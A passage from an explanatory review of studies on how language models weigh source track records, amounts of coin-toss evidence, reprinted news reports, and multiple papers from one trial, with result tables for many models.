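| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

GPT-6 Sol responded to a second observation here, which supports the explanation that it showed no effect in the other test because its records left no room for one. A new observation affected all five models' answers more than repetition or another messenger did, almost the reverse of the result with repeated tables. Both the models and the prompts differed between these tests. Zhang and colleagues told the models which observation each message came from, while the repeated tables carried only a user's name. Models may handle copied reports better if the prompt makes the copying explicit.

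### Restating the facts and adding a rule

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use the track records. Just before the final question, they added one of four texts: irrelevant material of similar length, a plain restatement of the relevant facts, the same facts organised by source, or the organised facts with a general rule. The rule told the model to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events. It didn't favour either answer. Across all 500 scenarios, the effects of swapping the records were:

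| Added text | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant material | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Organised facts and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped the two larger models, even though the facts were already in the prompt. The gain may come from the clearer statement or from its position next to the question. Organising the facts by source added little, but the rule added 39 points in one model and 47 in the other. Before the rule was added, the models could identify the better source but didn't use this to choose its answer.

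The rule did not change the smallest model's use of track records, but it raised that model's response to a second observation from 36.2 points to 58.2. An instruction that covers several kinds of evidence may therefore improve a model's use of one kind and not another. The researchers did not try these texts on Qwen3.8-27B.

It is also unclear whether the rule led the models to weigh the evidence more sensibly or they only followed an instruction to favour the better record. A test with records of 5/8 and 4/8 would help to distinguish the two, because other evidence should usually outweigh such a small difference.

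### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between recalled and stated reliability. With real outlets, a model has to recall the outlet's reputation, use it to judge the claim, and then weigh that judgement against its own answer. Putting a track record in the prompt removes the first step, and using an invented fact removes the last, because the model has no answer of its own. But supplying the record isn't enough, since GPT-5.4 and several Qwen models hardly used stated reliability either.

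Those models behaved similarly in two different tests. GPT-5.4 barely responded to stated percentages or to swapped records. Qwen3-32B didn't respond to the percentages either, and the three 27-billion-parameter Qwen models didn't respond to the swap. Claude models were in between both times. This consistency makes it less likely that the results depend on the details of one prompt. But the small models don't fit the pattern, because Qwen responded more than Gemma in the experiment by Guo and colleagues.

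Newer models may also be better at weighing source reliability. The most recent models in the experiment with real outlets were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old. All four models that Shapira and colleagues tested responded to stated accuracy. In the swap test, OpenAI's models went from 6.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 100 for GPT-6 Sol. The three large Qwen models showed no such trend, with 0.7 points for version 3.5, 4.0 for version 3.6 and zero for version 3.8. Repeating the real-outlet experiment with GPT-6 Sol would show whether it relies on reputations it has to recall as well as on stated records.

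Reasoning could also explain some of the differences. Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen models without written reasoning but used the providers' own settings for GPT-6 Sol and the other commercial models. The gap between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol might be smaller if both reasoned before answering. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* also turned reasoning off where possible. But the small models in the experiment by Guo and colleagues did reason, and they still gave much too little weight to stated accuracy.

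A model that tends to follow reliable sources could also look gullible in one study and discerning in the other, because the two score that behaviour differently. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, the sources with a stated accuracy always give a wrong answer, so following one described as 90% accurate counts as abandoning a correct answer. In the swap test, following the source with the better record counts as using the evidence.

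A model can score 100 points in the swap test without giving reliability the right weight, because always following the better record, however small the difference, earns the same score as calculating the odds. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because the swap might lower a model's confidence without changing its choice, or make the choice easier to overturn later. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), which describes some sources as accurate 95% or 55% of the time, is designed to separate a model's answer from the weight behind it. For track records, researchers could remove the 10:00 record, which makes the correct answer debatable, then vary the gap between the two observers in small steps, ask for probabilities and compare them with Bayes' rule.

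## How models count the amount and independence of evidence

A model can give the same answer after a trial of 50 people as after one of 5,000, even if it represents the difference in sample size. Researchers can measure how much evidence an answer reflects by adding more evidence and seeing how much the answer changes. If they add contrary results from 50 more people, an answer based on 5,000 should hardly change.

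In such tests, open models weigh the same evidence very differently depending on how the prompt presents it, unless they first write out the counts. Small models also treat reprints of a single report as confirmation, even when told they all come from one source.

### Equal predictions from unequal evidence

Suppose someone tosses a coin whose chance of heads is unknown, and every chance from 0 to 1 seems equally likely beforehand. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

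*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The predicted probability of heads is 0.5 after either one head in two tosses or 20 heads in 40. One more head raises it to 0.60 (3/5) in the first case but only to 0.51 (22/43) in the second.

The weight of a belief is the number of new observations it is worth. To measure it, *Same Answer, Different Future* fits a model's estimate after *m* new tosses to

estimate = *c* + *a* · *π* + *S* · *κ*

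Here *π* is the share of heads in the old evidence, *κ* is the share among the new tosses and *c* is a constant. The slope *a* measures how closely the estimate still follows the old evidence, and *S* how closely it follows the new. The weight is

*w* = *m* · *a* / *S*

For someone who follows the rule above, *a* = *n*/(*n* + *m* + 2) and *S* = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 2), so *w* = *n*. For example, with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, *w* = 16 × (64/82) / (16/82) = 64. A model with slopes of *a* = 0.5 and *S* = 0.4 would give the 64 old tosses a weight of only 20. Dividing *a* by *S* also cancels any general tendency to give answers close to 50%.

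In 1992, the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky drew a similar distinction between the strength of evidence, such as how lopsided a result is, and its weight, such as the number of cases. Recovery in 9 out of 10 patients is stronger evidence than recovery in 600 out of 1,000, but it has much less weight. They found that people's confidence depends more on strength than on weight. An evidence grade is usually closer to weight, since reviewers mark down a dramatic result from a tiny trial for imprecision.

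### What 64 coin tosses are worth

The researchers tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. The prompt either listed 64 outcomes in order, as a string of H and T, or summarised them, for example as 37 heads and 27 tails. The rule above treats the two as the same evidence. The researchers then added 16 new tosses, with 25% or 75% heads, and had the model answer without written reasoning. They asked either for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or for the probability of heads on the next toss. These are the weights for five of the models, all of which should be 64:

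| Model | Listed, next 100 tosses | Summarised, next 100 tosses | Listed, next toss | Summarised, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models counted the 64 tosses as 20 to 53 tosses when they were listed and as 9 to 151 when they were summarised. No simple correction would help, because a summary can count for several times as much as the list or less than half as much, depending on the model and the question.

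The difference remains when the starting estimates are nearly equal. The researchers paired lists and summaries that gave a model next-toss estimates within two percentage points of each other, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models that they ran themselves, the new tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a list. In Qwen3.8-27B, they moved it 2.5 times as far after a list, and in Qwen3-32B, they moved it about as far after one as after the other.

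Layout also affected how strongly Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next letter followed the 16 new outcomes. The slope was 0.36 when the outcomes began on a new line, compared with a correct value of 0.20, and zero when the same outcomes continued the old line.

Larger models did not give weights closer to 64. The weights were off by an average factor of 2.5 in the three largest models and 2.1 in the other six. However, larger models did seem to respond better to the stated number of tosses. In the three smallest, raising that number from 8 to 64 multiplied the summary's weight by at most 3.5 instead of 8. In two of the three largest, raising it from 16 to 64 multiplied the weight by 3.2 to 4.8, close to the correct factor of 4. These two models seem to track how much larger one body of evidence is than another, even though they often weight both incorrectly relative to new evidence.

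Written reasoning removed most of the problem. When three of the open models reasoned before answering, they gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were listed or summarised. The models nearly always wrote down the old and new counts, added them and calculated a proportion. They relied on what they had written even when it was wrong. In 179 of the 183 cases where a miscount by Qwen3.8-27B should have changed its answer, the answer fitted the miscount.

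Reasoning helped less when there was nothing to count. In another version, the prompt gave a source's report of the coin's probability of heads and stated how accurate the source was. After reasoning, the models gave this report as much weight as 3 to 9 tosses, but they used different methods. Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the report and used only the new tosses, while Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right. Risk of bias and indirectness, which make up much of an evidence grade, don't come as counts either.

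Some recent commercial models do better. In a slightly different format, Gemini 4 Argon, which hardly ever reasoned first, counted the 64 tosses as 58 to 64, and Claude Opus 5.5, which can't answer without reasoning, counted them as 66. GPT-6 Sol, without reasoning, gave lists a weight of 67 to 72 tosses and summaries a weight of 39 to 49. Language models can therefore avoid the large errors, though nobody outside the companies can tell how these models do it.

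### Whether a model keeps a count

The researchers propose that the open models hold an answer without the evidence behind it. On this account, a model keeps no running count of the evidence. It rereads the text each time it produces an answer, and what it recovers determines the strength of the belief.

Part of the argument comes from steering. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state for lists with 25% heads from the average for lists with 75%, and added the difference once, at the last few tokens of a list of 16 tosses. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, this changed the prediction about as much as a real change in the list would have, or more. But after 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the change remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen, compared with 42% and 43% when the change came from a real list. A passage of the same length about a town library did not remove the steered change, so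 the loss was due to the new tosses and not just the extra text. This would make sense if the models re-read the evidence, because no tosses in the prompt supported the steered prediction.

In a more direct test on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers stopped all tokens after the 64 outcomes from drawing on the first 48. The hidden states of the last 16 outcomes had already drawn on the earlier ones, so they could have kept a running count. But the weight, measured on the model's prediction of the next letter, fell from 14.4 tosses to 4.2.

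They also calculated a direction that separates lists of 64 tosses from lists of 8. It was nearly the same whatever the share of heads, so a probe could probably use it to tell the two kinds of list apart. But adding it to a list of 8 left the weight at 3 to 5 tosses in Llama-3.1-8B and 2 to 3 in Qwen3.8-27B, while real lists of 64 had weights of 17 and 21. The models don't appear to use the direction to weigh evidence, and it may represent only the length of the text. Conversely, if models do recover weight by re-reading the prompt, a probe on the last token of a claim could miss information about the amount of evidence that the model is able to use.

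Qwen3.8-27B is an exception to the steering result. After 16 new tosses, it kept 34% to 61% of the steered change, more than the 29% it kept of the change from a real list. Three quarters of its layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to earlier tokens, which might let the model store a steered prediction as if evidence supported it. But the researchers could steer only one such model, so they can't separate the effect of its design from that of its newer training.

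### How far coin tosses generalise

Coin-toss problems have an exact right answer, but tosses are simpler than studies. Every toss carries the same amount of information, whereas one well-run trial can be worth more than several poor ones. A reader of medical papers may also have good reason to let a new trial outweigh older ones, for instance because its methods are better, while recent tosses of a coin with a fixed chance of heads deserve no extra weight.

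The lists also test counting, which matters little for reading research because papers and reviews normally give totals. Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.8-27B counted the heads in a list of 64 correctly only 5% to 13% of the time. The summaries are therefore the better guide to how a model would treat "39 trials with 7,989 participants", but their weights varied the most.

These tests put all the evidence in the prompt and did not examine beliefs that models acquire in training. If a user asks about balance exercises and falls without pasting in any studies, any sense the model has of how well supported the finding is would have to come from training.

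### Reprints of one report

Sixty-four coin tosses count as 64 observations because no toss affects another, but ten newspapers that reprint one agency story provide little more evidence than one newspaper would. Earlier experiments showed that repeated text can reverse a model's preference between sources, and that some models respond strongly when two observations are separate. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested reprints directly in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*.

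They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, such as where someone was born, and attributed them to invented news outlets. The model had to say whether each claim was true. Sometimes a note said that all the reports were reprints of the same wire story and therefore one source. In another version, a table listed the original source of each report without any instruction. The models accepted the following shares of the claims:

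| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies and note | Three copies and table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% | 42% |
| phi4 (14 billion) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% | 1% |

Copies strongly influenced the two small models, and the note made no significant difference to either. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, so it was responding to the number of outlets. Both models accepted fewer claims after ten copies (44% and 50%) than after three, so neither was simply counting reports.

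Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but seems to have overcorrected. If three reprints count as one source, the model should accept about 64% of the claims, as it does after one report, but it accepted none. It also rejected all the true claims about invented people when they came with the note. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treats the note as a warning instead of counting sources.

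The forced choice between "true" and "false" may explain much of this. When the model could also answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of claims after one report and 59% after three copies. After three copies with the note, it always answered "unsure", so it treated labeled reprints much like a single report. Even so, the model responded mainly to notes that lowered the value of the evidence. A note saying that three differently worded reports were rewrites of one story cut acceptance from 100% to 36%, while a note falsely saying that identical copies were independent had no significant effect.

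The models had no other information about the invented people, and they accepted true and false claims about them at nearly the same rates. Copies had less influence on familiar subjects. For example, phi4 accepted 7% of false claims about known facts when it saw no report and 24% after it saw three copies. All four models are also much less capable than the best current ones.

### Training on duplicated news

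Reprints are common in the text that models learn from. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many of the articles that would have matched. Most of the matches they checked came from news agencies, papers with the same owner, or licensed content.

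They then simulated a small model that keeps training on the news, with a second model deciding which claims it should learn. Each false claim had one original report and ten copies. When phi4 was the judge and received every report, it accepted 57% of the false claims. When it received only one report from each group of detected copies, it accepted 33%, and the share of false claims about invented people that the small model learned fell from 83% to 51%. Across the four judges, removing detected copies reduced accepted false claims by 10 to 24 percentage points and accepted true claims by at most 4.2 points. It helped least with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already accepted most claims from a single report.

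Repeating a claim in the training data made little difference by itself. Without a judge, the small model absorbed 86% of the false claims about invented people when it trained on every copy and 83% when it trained on only the first report of each claim. But the procedure repeated recent reports and replayed earlier claims, so the model probably saw even a single report several times. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model would absorb a claim more readily in pretraining if it appeared in ten papers instead of one.

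Reworded copies are also hard to detect. A detector based on shared phrases caught none of the articles that a language model had rewritten. Checking whether a later report added new names, dates or figures caught 91% of phi4's rewrites. In a test with claims inserted into real articles, using both methods reduced the share of reworded false claims that phi4 accepted from 67% to 14%. However, checking for new details caught only 17% of cases where journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add their own details. Neither method helped when two sources had agreed to publish the same false claim.

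### Several papers from one trial

Medical papers pose a similar problem because one trial can lead to a main report and several later analyses that share few sentences. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models count such papers as separate studies. In one case, they gave the model the main report of a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, then a later analysis of the same trial and a report of a different trial.

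On three medical topics, GPT-5.5 correctly picked the paper from a separate trial over a later analysis of the original trial every time. But when asked in separate conversations to assess the combined evidence, it marked the later analysis as independent corroboration in all 15 attempts. It didn't make this mistake when the added text was an exact duplicate. As with track records, the model could identify the relevant fact but didn't use it in its assessment.

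On two further topics, Krishna and colleagues added study identifiers and told GPT-5.5 to combine evidence by trial. Its errors fell from four out of five to none, and it still counted the separate trial. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, continued to make the mistake every time. GPT-5.5's improvement allows a less worrying explanation of its original error: it may have taken "independent corroboration" to mean another paper that agrees. The error was also in a label, so the overall verdict could still have been right.

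### Sources that are partly independent

Two papers from one trial are not worth two trials, but the second can still add something, such as longer follow-up. When *k* sources have errors with a correlation of *ρ*, a standard formula for measurements gives their worth in independent sources:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

For example, three sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent ones. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether models can make this adjustment. Their prompts contained six yes-or-no reports, three from each of two sources, and stated how reliable and how closely related the reports were. The exact values for yes-or-no reports differ slightly from the formula. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.27 at 0.6.

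Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched these values almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the three reports too much weight, 2.64 and 2.18, and GPT-6 Luna gave them too little, 0.67 and 0.78. Only Opus and Sol used a reasoning mode, but Haiku could still write out its working in the reply, which seems to have helped. When the researchers told it not to show its reasoning, its replies became much shorter and its share of almost exact answers fell from 38% to 8%. Even when it could show its working, it gave related reports too much weight. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests that most models are sensitive to at least some kinds of dependence between sources.

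Telling a model to count each source only once can increase its error. Shao and colleagues gave this instruction even when the three reports from each source were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction, and their typical error rose from almost zero to about 21 percentage points. The instruction reduced Haiku's typical error from 18 points to 3 when each source's reports always agreed, but raised it from 12 to 21 when they were independent. A rule to count each trial once should therefore still let the model use new information from later papers. The near-perfect scores also depended on the correlations being stated, and real papers don't state them.

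### Combining size, number and independence

An evidence grade has to take account of how many studies there are, how large they are and whether they are separate. Suppose three papers each report that 60% of 200 patients improved with a drug, but two of the papers describe the same trial. The evidence therefore covers 400 patients. A new trial then finds that only 40% of 200 patients improved. The pooled result depends on how a model counts the older papers:

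| Treatment of the older papers | Patients counted | Share improved, with the new trial |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 | 53% |
| Every paper counts as a separate trial | 600 | 55% |
| Both trials get a third of their proper weight | 133 | 48% |
| Both errors | 200 | 50% |

Double counting changes little here, but giving the older trials a third of their proper weight turns a majority into a minority, and several models underweighted the coin tosses by about that much. A model that makes both errors comes closer to the right answer than one that only underweights the trials, because the errors partly cancel. A sensible overall grade is therefore weak evidence that a model has counted the studies properly. To test whether it has, researchers would have to vary the number of patients while keeping the number of trials the same, and separately vary how many of the papers come from one trial.
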